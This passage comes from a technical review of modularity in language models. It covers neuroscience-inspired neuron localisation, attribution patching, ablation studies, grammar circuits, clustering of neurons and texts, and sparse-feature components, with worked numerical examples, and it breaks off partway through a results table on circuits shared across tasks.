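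Researchers can instead decide what each expert should do. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts modelled on brain networks, including ones for language, logic and social reasoning. They then trained the model on a curriculum designed to make the experts specialise. (Ordinary language models may develop some of this organisation without such training, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues.)

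Disabling an expert caused substantial drops in performance, which is better evidence of the expert's function than routing alone. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used tests that neuroscientists developed to locate networks in the brain. The language test identified units in the language expert, and the test for demanding problem-solving mainly identified units in the logic expert. The test for reasoning about other people's minds did not identify the social expert, and AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to too few test items.

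The model matched or outperformed comparable baselines on reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main limitation is that the designers had to choose the experts' categories beforehand. A logic expert might be a useful place to look for a reasoning error, but designers would not train an expert for a kind of deception they had not anticipated. An expert's label also doesn't explain how it works, since each expert is itself a large network.

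### Separation, meaning and the size of the search

A modular network should be easier to understand because researchers can study one module at a time. This requires the modules to be separate, so that researchers lose little by ignoring the rest of the network, and meaningful, so that they know which module to study.

Separating a network into clusters can reduce the number of weights researchers have to search, and knowing what each cluster does can reduce it further. For example, a matrix connecting two layers of 64 neurons has 4,096 weights. If each layer is divided into four clusters of 16, and each cluster connects to only one cluster in the other layer, 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 weights remain, a quarter of the original number. If researchers also know which cluster handles the behaviour they care about, they need to examine only 256 weights, a sixteenth of the original number.

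Researchers could identify the relevant cluster without labels by disabling each cluster in turn and seeing which one affects the behaviour, but this works only if the behaviour depends on one cluster much more than on the others. Redundancy can hide a cluster's role, as it did in the Fashion-MNIST network and may do in the clustered GPT-2. If all the modules contribute to every answer, as in Liu and colleagues' adding network, removing any one will severely reduce performance. In either case, the researcher has four cleanly separated clusters but no reason to study one before the others.

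Researchers studying a network without modules therefore face at least two difficulties. They have more connections to trace, and they don't know where to look. The comparisons of circuit size measure the first difficulty reasonably well, but none of these experiments measured how much time researchers would save if they had a reliable map of modules.

A network trained to be modular would also need to resemble the models that people use, or replace them. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect the two kinds of model by training a weight-sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark instead of a double one. A similar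 experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

They chose both signals by hand, and the ordinary model had only four layers. For large models, they propose building a sparse counterpart for only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take less compute than covering everything the model does.

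## Neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning in language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda looked for functional modules in six large language models that had not been trained to be modular. They used neuroscience to decide which modules to look for. In the human brain, different networks of regions support language, reasoning about the physical world, and theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people think and feel. A fourth, the multiple-demand network, supports solving difficult formal problems in areas such as arithmetic, logic and computer code. Han and colleagues asked whether tasks that use the same brain network also depend on the same neurons in a language model.

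### Minimal pairs in four domains

They assembled 46 tasks: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning, nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning. Each task consists of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ in a detail that changes the answer. One arithmetic pair is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". In a social pair, Ali has just won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels. The language pairs mostly test grammar, such as whether "stand" or "stands" should follow "the actresses". Some physical pairs differ in more than one detail. In one pair, a rubber duck falls into a bath or an iron chain falls into a swimming pool, and the model has to say whether the object floats or sinks.

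The models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each model, the researchers used only the pairs for which it answered both versions correctly, and they left out any task where it did so on fewer than 60 per cent of pairs. Guessing would get both versions right on 25 per cent of pairs.

### The attribution score

To measure how much one neuron matters, a researcher could run the alternative version of a problem, set that neuron to its activation from the original version, and see how far the answer moves back towards the original. But even the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million neurons in its feedforward blocks (the parts of each layer outside attention), so this would take over a million runs for each pair of versions. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from one run on each version and one gradient calculation.

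Let L be the model's preference for the original answer, meaning the score it gives that answer minus the score it gives the alternative. The gradient ∂L/∂z_i is the rate at which L changes when the activation z_i of neuron i changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the size of a change gives an estimate of its effect, so the estimated effect of restoring neuron i is

attribution_i = (z_i,original − z_i,alternative) · ∂L/∂z_i

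For example, the original text might be "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and the alternative "The key on the table", which calls for "is". Four invented neurons show how the score works.

| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

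Neuron A responds to the plural and makes "are" more likely. Neuron B responds the same way but doesn't affect the answer. Neuron C strongly affects the choice of verb but doesn't distinguish the two sentences. Neuron D's response makes the wrong verb more likely.

The estimate assumes that a neuron's effect grows linearly with its activation. If neuron A's effect stopped growing once its activation reached 1.0, restoring it would add only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to L, a fifth of the estimate. Han and colleagues therefore used the scores to choose neurons, which they then tested by ablation.

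For each task, they added up the scores over all pairs and selected the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). Neurons that do the same thing in both versions, like neuron C, score zero no matter how much the model needs them. The method also measures neurons only at the last token before the answer. The "language neurons" it finds are therefore mostly ones that help choose between word forms, and it would miss many that the model needs to read the prompt.

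### Overlap and ablation

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both of their sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 1,000 neurons each, those averages correspond to about 229 and 58 shared neurons.

For two tasks in the same domain, typically fewer than a quarter of the neurons selected for one are also selected for the other. But two random sets of 1,000 neurons from a million would share only about one neuron, so even tasks in different domains overlap far more than expected by chance. Some of that overlap may come from neurons that influence almost every task, the problem that Shilov and colleagues corrected for. A domain in these models looks more like a collection of partly overlapping sets of neurons than a single block.

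The overlaps still had a clear pattern. A clustering algorithm used them, without the domain labels, to sort the tasks into four groups that largely matched the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones, was 0.78. The researchers set the number of groups to four, so the result doesn't show that the tasks naturally form four groups. The pattern was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between one model's overlaps and another's. The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, though language neurons also appeared in early ones, so the domains don't correspond to separate bands of layers.

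For the ablation test, Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons selected for one task while the model performed another, replacing each neuron's activation with its value from the alternative version of the second task. Across all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, this lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when the tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
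|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning show double dissociations. The evidence for a social module is weaker because the difference between social tasks and the others was not statistically significant.

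Formal reasoning has a large influence on the overall averages because its 20 tasks account for 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. Some of these tasks are closely related, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

Replacing activations with those for the opposite answer also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, as well as removing information. In Qwen2.5-32B, doing this to formal-reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to zero lowered them by only 6.2. Scores still fell more within each domain than outside it, so the choice of method affects the size of the effect more than its pattern.

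To show the damage in free text, the researchers also asked the same model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model gave correct physics in faulty English when they set its language neurons to zero, and fluent but incorrect answers when they did the same to its physical-reasoning neurons. For this demonstration they zeroed the top 5 per cent of neurons, fifty times as many as in the main experiment.

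### Ability, wording and format

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so the overlap might reflect vocabulary more than reasoning. As one check, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters that does well only on the language tasks. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between them, compared with an average of 4.4 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. The separation between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to depend on whether the model can do the reasoning.

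But the way GPT-2 failed makes the comparison less informative. It usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem, so little of its activity distinguished them. It would probably show weak overlap whether the overlap in large models came from reasoning or from something simpler, such as a shared way of handling the prompt.

In a more direct check, they clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best text-based measure, from a model trained to represent the meaning of sentences, reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the neurons. They then tested whether sharing a domain still predicted overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did, but the effect was much smaller with the sentence-meaning measure (0.14 standard deviations) than with the three simpler measures (0.38 to 0.47). Shared meaning may therefore explain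 a fair part, but not all, of the grouping.

Format could also contribute. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, with the same question and two solved examples before the problem. Testing each kind of reasoning in several unrelated formats would help separate the effect of format from that of the kind of reasoning.

### Circuits for grammar in smaller models

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, came to a more mixed conclusion. They tested a distinction that Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues had drawn in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get the form of language right, including grammar and the choice of words, and in humans it relies on the language network. Functional competence is the ability to use language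 to achieve something, which may require reasoning, knowledge of the world or an understanding of other people. (Formal competence in this sense has nothing to do with formal reasoning, which counts as functional.)

They chose five tasks of each type. The form tasks, which were mostly about grammar, included subject–verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included naming a country's capital and tracking which object is in which box. The five models had 2 to 8 billion parameters.

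For each task, they searched for a circuit that was sufficient as well as necessary. They ranked the connections between a model's components with a version of attribution patching that uses gradients at several points between the two inputs, which reduces the straight-line error. They then kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when every other connection carried activity from the alternative input. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness:

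F = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_full − m_corrupted)

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. If the full model scores 0.8, the fully corrupted model −0.6 and the circuit 0.6, then F is 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86.

They compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the quantity that Han and colleagues calculated, but for connections instead of neurons. Cross-task faithfulness is F for one task's circuit on another task.

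| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| two grammar tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| one of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05 |

(The last row has two values for faithfulness because either circuit can perform the other's task.) Grammar circuits shared few connections with functional circuits, and hardly more with each other. Hanna and colleagues found no single grammar region of the kind the brain's language network would suggest. Clustering by cross-task faithfulness gave a clearer division, separating all the grammar tasks from all the functional ones. Even so, a typical grammar circuit recovered only 11 per cent of a model's performance on another grammar task.

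The two measures can give different results because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits of 100 connections that share ten have an overlap of about 5 per cent, but if those ten account for most of each circuit's effect on the output, each circuit might perform the other's task quite well. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a valid measure of similarity. They go slightly further in the abstract of the journal version and suggest that grammar tasks share a set of mechanisms, although not every task needs all of them.

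All circuits of both types included every feedforward block in the model, and most of the shared connections ran between these blocks at every depth. Removing this common backbone at least halved the size of the circuits but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Arithmetic in symbols and a task of repeating random tokens still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the grammar tasks, so the fact that functional tasks also involve reading sentences does not fully explain the remaining overlap.

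### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The grammar tasks overlap by similar amounts in the two studies, 9.9 per cent in one and 15 per cent in the other. The overlap between grammar and everything else differs much more, at 1.0 per cent for Han and colleagues and 11 per cent for Hanna and colleagues. Neurons and connections are not strictly comparable, but this difference suggests that the main question is why Hanna and colleagues found so much sharing across domains.

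The cut-off probably explains much of this. When Han and colleagues selected more neurons for each task, the domains became less distinct.

| Share of neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

A circuit that has to perform a task without the rest of the model must include many parts that are less specialised. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71 per cent of a model's connections, and the one for remembering the colours of objects contained 3.00 per cent. Circuits for grammar tasks overlapped with each other about 1.4 times as much as they did with circuits for functional tasks, the same ratio that Han and colleagues found at their loosest cut-off. Specialisation seems to be concentrated in the most influential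 neurons, while many of the supporting parts serve several domains.

Task choice also matters. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues showed this for 67 grammatical phenomena in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026). In seven models with up to 7.2 billion parameters, they found the 1 per cent of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. Different tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this hat", "these hats") shared 68.9 per cent of their units on average, and tests of subject–verb agreement shared 40.3 per cent. But tests of negative polarity items (words such as "ever" and "any" that usually need a negative context) shared only 6.8 per cent, and tests of quantifiers shared 2.1 per cent, not far above the 1 per cent expected by chance. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that models have units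 for agreement but no general-purpose syntax units. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) likewise found no unified mechanism for negative polarity items, though it found one for sentences in which a phrase has moved from its usual position, as in many questions.

Five of the eight language tasks that Han and colleagues used test agreement, three of them between determiners and nouns. In ten of the 28 possible pairs of language tasks, therefore, both tasks test agreement. This is clearly true of only one of the ten pairs of grammar tasks in the circuit study, so grammar would naturally look less unified there. The choice of tasks could help explain why Han and colleagues saw a coherent language domain and the other group did not, but it cannot explain the difference in sharing between grammar and reasoning.

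Unit size alone is an unlikely explanation. Hanna and colleagues ran their analysis on both whole components and individual neurons, and in both cases grammar tasks overlapped no more with each other than with tasks of other types. However, their "neurons" were the values that each component adds to the residual stream, not the hidden neurons inside the feedforward blocks. Their neuron circuits were also very large, closer in size to the component circuits, which included about a quarter of the model. Neither study tested small sets of hidden neurons in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

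Model size is harder to rule out. The separation did not increase steadily with size between 24 and 123 billion parameters, but the smaller models fall below that range. Also, only the larger models had been trained to follow instructions. Applying both measures to the same tasks and models would settle most of these questions.

Despite these differences, in all the studies the division is clearer in what components do than in which components are involved. In the 46-task study, neurons from the same domain overlapped about four times as much as neurons from different domains, but ablating neurons from the same domain did about ten times as much damage as ablating neurons from a different one.

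### Localisers borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists usually find the brain's language network with a localiser, a pair of conditions that differ in the ability being studied. People in a scanner read sentences and lists of non-words, and the language network consists of the regions that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same kind of test, using 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words. They selected the units in each layer's output whose activity differed most between the two.

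Setting these units to zero had large effects in all ten models tested. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally wrote "jumps over the lazy dog", but without the top 1 per cent of its language units it wrote variations on "foxfool". Removing only 0.125 per cent of units, which would be about 160 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, clearly lowered scores on language tests, while removing the same number of random units had little effect.

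Hanna and colleagues doubt that this identifies a language network. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and small changes to them can ruin a model's output. A search for large differences in activity tends to find such units, whatever their function. Random units are a poor control because they seldom include the outliers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked for the problem in their own work by splitting grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and running the localiser on them. The units it found in different halves of the data overlapped by only about 1 per cent, as expected by chance. Outliers therefore do not explain their results, but the original experiment used a different contrast, so this check does not rule out the problem there.

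The two kinds of language unit also differ in their effect on other tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot do any task that comes in words, because it can no longer understand the question. The language neurons that Han and colleagues found had almost no effect on reasoning, most likely because comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair cancels out whatever both need. Han and colleagues' finding that language is separate from reasoning applies to choosing between word forms, not to understanding text in general.

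The localisers for reasoning gave inconsistent results. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for multiple-demand units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about people who held false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or signs. Ablation gave evidence of specialised multiple-demand units in only three of ten models, and of specialised theory-of-mind units in four.

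A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more negative results. It tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the selected units did no more damage than removing random units. In one mathematics test, removing the least active units did significantly more damage. Removing the units selected for arithmetic also hurt performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than removing the units selected for theory of mind.

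This does not show that the models lack reasoning modules. A localiser finds units that are more active in one condition, but some of these, like neuron B in the example, may not affect the answer. Attribution patching takes this effect into account, which may be why it gave a clearer division. A contrast based on ten stories may also be too narrow. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) points out that theory of mind may not be a single ability. Han and colleagues grouped emotions, beliefs, relationships and moral judgments together, which could explain why social reasoning had the lowest overlap within its domain.

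### Why specialisation might arise

A common explanation for specialisation in the brain is that it saves energy. Active neurons use a lot of energy, and fewer need to be active if each kind of task has its own small set. Han and colleagues point out that nothing in a language model's training penalises the number of active neurons. If language models specialise anyway, saving energy cannot be the only possible cause of specialisation.

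They propose that specialisation prevents interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to parse the sentence, rule out suspects by logic, infer someone's motive and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If these computations shared neurons, their signals could mix. Learning would also suffer, because an adjustment that improved physical reasoning could disturb social reasoning.

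Language neurons overlapped least with the neurons for other domains, which fits this account. Almost every task requires grammar alongside some other ability, so interference with grammar should be especially harmful. But the study included no training experiments to test the idea. Researchers could test it directly by varying how often two kinds of reasoning occur in the same training text and measuring whether their neurons separate more when the two occur together more often.

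Networks can avoid interference without using separate neurons, as Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks did. Interference alone therefore doesn't explain why large language models use separate neurons.

### Convergence between brains and models

Han and colleagues compare their finding to convergent evolution. Bats and whales evolved echolocation independently, which suggests it is a good solution to a problem they share. If brains and language models separate the same four abilities, modularity may similarly be a general property of intelligent systems.

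The analogy with human brains is weaker than it looks because the models learned from text that people wrote, and that text may partly reflect how human thinking is divided. A model trained mostly on something other than human language would provide a more independent comparison.

The evidence that models specialise is also stronger than the evidence that their specialisation follows the human brain's arrangement. The researchers took the four domains from brain research and chose tasks to represent each. Many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so assigning them to a brain network is a hypothesis. The battery has few problems that fall between domains, such as a physics question that requires arithmetic or a story about someone's mistaken belief about a machine. If such problems formed their own groups or connected the existing groups, the four-way division would look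 less natural.

The match with the brain is also incomplete. The human language network responds to both grammar and word meaning, whereas language models use largely different units for agreement and for negative polarity items. Brain networks occupy particular regions, but the models' neurons for the four domains are mixed together in the same layers. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* argues that language models lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems and partly resemble the more distributed brains of birds and small mammals.

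The ablation results are good evidence that large language models contain groups of neurons that matter much more for one kind of task than for others. They do not show that the models' most important divisions are the ones neuroscientists would draw. Methods that group neurons without choosing the domains first can test that more easily.

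## Modules found by grouping units that are active together

Han and colleagues chose four domains and then looked for the neurons that serve them. Researchers can also start without choosing domains, by running a model on many texts, recording which units are active on each, and grouping the units that tend to be active together. This could reveal unexpected divisions, but units can be active on the same texts without contributing to the same result.

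*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, an informal project from 2022, tried a simple version of this approach on two of Meta's OPT language models. It compared the models' activations on four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. The papers produced similar activations but the news articles did not, and the project found no strong evidence for or against modules. It also proposed a demanding test for a code-writing module, in which researchers would remove the rest of the model, prompt what remains with Shakespeare and check whether it returns code.

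### Dividing neurons and texts together

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for modules in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They made a table with a row for each feedforward neuron and a column for each text. Each entry is the neuron's average absolute activation over the text, rescaled so that every neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across texts. An entry of 2 means the neuron is much more active on that text than usual.

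In this method, a module is a set of neurons paired with a set of texts on which they are unusually active. Every neuron and every text must belong to exactly one of K modules, and the researchers choose K. The method looks for the division with the highest value of

L = ξ · B

The first factor, ξ, is the average of all entries whose neuron and text are in the same module. The second is a balance score,

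B = K / Σ_k [1 / (|U_k| · |S_k|)]

where |U_k| and |S_k| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module k.

There are too many possible divisions to try, so Yu and colleagues use an algorithm called IterD. It starts from a division produced by a standard clustering method. It holds the texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L. It then holds the neurons fixed and does the same for the texts, alternating between the two steps until nothing moves. The result may not be the best division, because improving it further might require moving several neurons or texts at once.

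Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five standard clustering methods. They also tested how well a simple classifier could identify a text's category, such as mathematics or translation, from the average activity of each module's neurons. These are the results for the largest model with ten modules.

| Method | ξ | B (millions) | L (millions) | Category identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.64 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
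| Mini-batch k-means | 0.62 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 73.4% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 0.52 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 73.0% |
| Spectral clustering | 0.38 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 61.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.52 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 64.9% |
| IterD | 0.70 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |

IterD has by far the highest L, but it was the only method designed to maximise L. The classifier gives a fairer comparison, and there IterD led the next best method by only two percentage points. With 20 modules it also led by about two points, with 81.8 per cent accuracy against 79.9. Guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues did not test random groups of neurons, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy depends on finding the right groups.

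### How the balance score shapes the answer

The balance score, B, is higher when modules are closer in size. This prevents the method from producing one huge module and many tiny ones. Suppose there are four neurons and four texts. Dividing them into two modules, each with two neurons and two texts, gives a B of 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4. Putting three neurons and three texts in one module and the rest in the other gives a B of 2/(1/9 + 1) = 1.8. The unequal division can score higher overall only if its ξ is more than twice as high.

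This can lead the method to reject the correct answer. For example, a network might have ten neurons and be tested on ten texts. Nine neurons respond equally to the first nine texts and not at all to the tenth, and the last neuron responds only to the tenth. The correct answer is one module of nine neurons and one module of a single neuron. After rescaling, the scores are as follows.

| Division | ξ | B | L |
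|---|---|---|---|
| nine neurons and texts, one neuron and text | 0.37 | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| first five neurons and texts, last five neurons and texts | 0.07 | 25 | 1.67 |

The equal division cuts the large module in half and still scores more than twice as high.

The real results show the same pressure towards modules of equal size. For N neurons, M texts and K modules, B cannot exceed N · M/K², which it reaches when all modules are the same size. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 feedforward neurons, and Yu and colleagues used 7,000 texts to find the modules, so the maximum for ten modules is about 37 million. IterD reached 35.9 million, or 97 per cent of the maximum. Its modules are therefore nearly equal in size, which is due more to the objective than to the model. If Qwen2.5 used ten times as many neurons for general knowledge as for arithmetic, the method would probably not reveal it.

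The number of modules is also a choice. The ten-module division of the 3-billion-parameter model included modules for algorithmic programming, mathematics and physics, role-playing, and writing. With 20 modules, programming split into more specialised groups, including one for analysing and debugging code and one for software and systems. Writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions. But doubling the number of equal-sized modules has to break up the larger ones, and the objective cannot be used to determine the right number. The maximum of B shrinks with K², so L fell from 64.6 million with five modules to 9.0 million with 20 in the largest model.

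The choice of texts probably also helped to produce clean groups. Yu and colleagues took 1,200 texts from each of seven categories, including coding, mathematics, translation and ethics, and excluded any text that fitted more than one. The algorithm had no access to the category labels, but people had already sorted the texts into categories of equal size that didn't overlap.

### Shared activity without a test of function

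Yu and colleagues named the modules by giving a language model the texts that activated each one most and asking what those texts had in common. Some of the names refer more to a type of input, such as short, direct queries or non-English text, than to a function.

The modules were spread differently across the 3-billion-parameter model's 36 layers. The information retrieval module was concentrated in the first few layers, while the programming module had the most neurons in layer 23. One module for non-English text had neurons mainly in the early and late layers. This is consistent with the model converting other languages into a more English-like form and back again, though the neuron counts alone are not enough to show this.

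A heat map of the ten modules shows high activity when neurons and texts belong to the same module and low activity elsewhere. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the modules are separate. But part of the contrast arises because each neuron's entries average zero, which means that a neuron with above-average activity on its own module's texts must have below-average activity on the others.

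The study includes no ablation, so it does not show whether the groups are functional modules. The method compares neurons only by what activates them, and Lange and colleagues found that this poorly predicts the neurons' effects.

It also has no null model. Pure noise is unlikely to explain the result. If the entries were independent random numbers, a neuron's average over the best of ten fixed groups of 700 texts would be only about 0.06, far below the observed 0.70. An untrained network would be a harder test, because code, Chinese and English prose consist of different tokens, and even random weights turn different tokens into different activations. IterD would therefore probably find modules in an untrained Qwen model too, much as Pochinkov and colleagues found apparent specialisation in untrained models. In any case, IterD cannot return zero modules. Comparing ξ between the trained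 and untrained models would show how much training adds.

### Features that are active together

Because of superposition, a neuron may belong to several groups at once, so some researchers have grouped SAE features instead. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted how often features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, were active in the same passages. They used spectral clustering to sort the features into two or three "lobes", one of which was most active on code and mathematics.

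Features in the same lobe also tended to point in similar directions. The match was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels on one measure, and 74 above the average for random directions on another. These figures rule out activity and direction being unrelated, but they are little help in deciding whether two or three lobes is the right number. Li and colleagues did not test what the lobes do.

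Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for much smaller groups and did test them. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three examples for other countries, with an SAE at every layer. For each prompt, the method has four steps:

- Keep the features that are among the five most active in their layer at any token.
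- Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
- Discard features that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in general text.
- Treat each set of features that remains connected as a component.

For most prompts, only two or three components had much effect on the answer when Deng and colleagues removed them. In the China example, one represented the country and another the idea of a capital city. The model normally gave Beijing a probability of 97 per cent. Without the China component, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, so it still named capitals but apparently no longer had the information about which country was meant.

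The researchers then removed the China component and amplified one for Nigeria that they had found with another prompt. With this change, the model output "Abuja" when asked for the capital of China. When they instead replaced the capital component with one for languages, it output "Chinese". Replacing both components produced "English", Nigeria's official language.

They repeated this for 10 countries, 11 words to translate and 8 verbs to transform, for example into the past tense. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the amplified components.

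| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The concept is the country or word in the question, and the relation is what the question asks about it. A larger model, Gemma 2 9B, gave similar results for countries, with success rates of 93, 97 and 92 per cent.

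The failures among verbs were concentrated in synonyms, antonyms and the past tense, and switching the model to any of these never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle these relations, since a good synonym depends on context and cannot come from promoting a fixed set of words.

Concept and relation components also occupied different layers. All the word and verb components and eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, and some continued through nearly the whole network. Most relation components were confined to the last quarter to half of the layers. This is consistent with the model first identifying the country and later selecting the fact about it.

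### What the feature components establish

The evidence that these components affect the answer is strong, even though the study has no null model. A random set of features would be very unlikely to make the model output "Abuja". The researchers also used differently worded questions for the replacement tests, so the components were not specific to one prompt. An untrained network might well produce connected features, but it could not name capitals, so it would fail the test.

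The components for country facts were specific enough to do well on the test for a functional module, but those for verbs were not. Removing the country components left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent on other country facts and on verbs, and at 93 per cent on translation. Removing the verb components lowered accuracy on all three tasks to between 63 and 73 per cent.

It is less clear that a component consists of several parts working together. Suppose one feature has activations of 0, 0, 5 and 0 on four tokens, and a feature in the next layer has 0, 0, 2 and 0. Their correlation is 1, as it would be for any two features active on the same single token. Because all layers share the residual stream, a feature for China in one layer is likely to have a counterpart in the next. Some components may therefore be a single piece of information represented in several layers.

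Deng and colleagues compared intervening on each component with intervening on its single most influential feature. For country facts, the single feature succeeded 83 per cent of the time for concepts, 83 per cent for relations and 75 per cent for both, compared with 96, 93 and 90 per cent for whole components. They concluded that populations of features represent the concepts. But using a whole component also means intervening in many layers instead of one, which could account for some of the improvement.

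The search was also partly manual. The researchers chose prompts that varied one concept and one relation at a time, then selected the relevant components by hand. For translation and verbs, they had to combine several components to represent one concept or relation. Published feature descriptions were an unreliable guide. For example, none of the components from prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain. The method can group features without labels, but so far it has done so only for small questions with known parts.

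### Circuits that several tasks share

A third method, ModCirc, looks for small circuits that a model uses in more than one task. He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, hope to build a vocabulary of such circuits, so that researchers studying a new task can reuse explanations they already have. They set out five criteria for a good vocabulary:

- Consistency: a circuit has the same function in different tasks.
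- Locality: its parts are close together in the network and behave similarly.
- Reusability: it appears in the circuits for a large share of tasks.
- Composability: when one circuit feeds another, their functions combine logically.
- Globality: the total number of circuits, and the number that any one task uses, stay within set limits.

ModCirc begins with named tasks. It converts each task to multiple-choice questions and uses a form of attribution patching to find the ten most influential components in every layer. It then keeps only the components that appear in the circuits of at least two tasks. A small neural network divides these shared components into modules, with rewards for locality and composability, and a language model describes what each module seems to respond to.

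He and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter medical language model. They used four medical tasks to find the modules and four others to evaluate them. One baseline used random pieces of the same shared parts.

| Criterion | ModCirc, range over four tasks | Random pieces, range over four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reusability | 0.32–0.37 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Consistency | 0.26–0.40 | 0.26–0.39 |
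| Composability | 0.70–1.00 | 0.65–1.00 |

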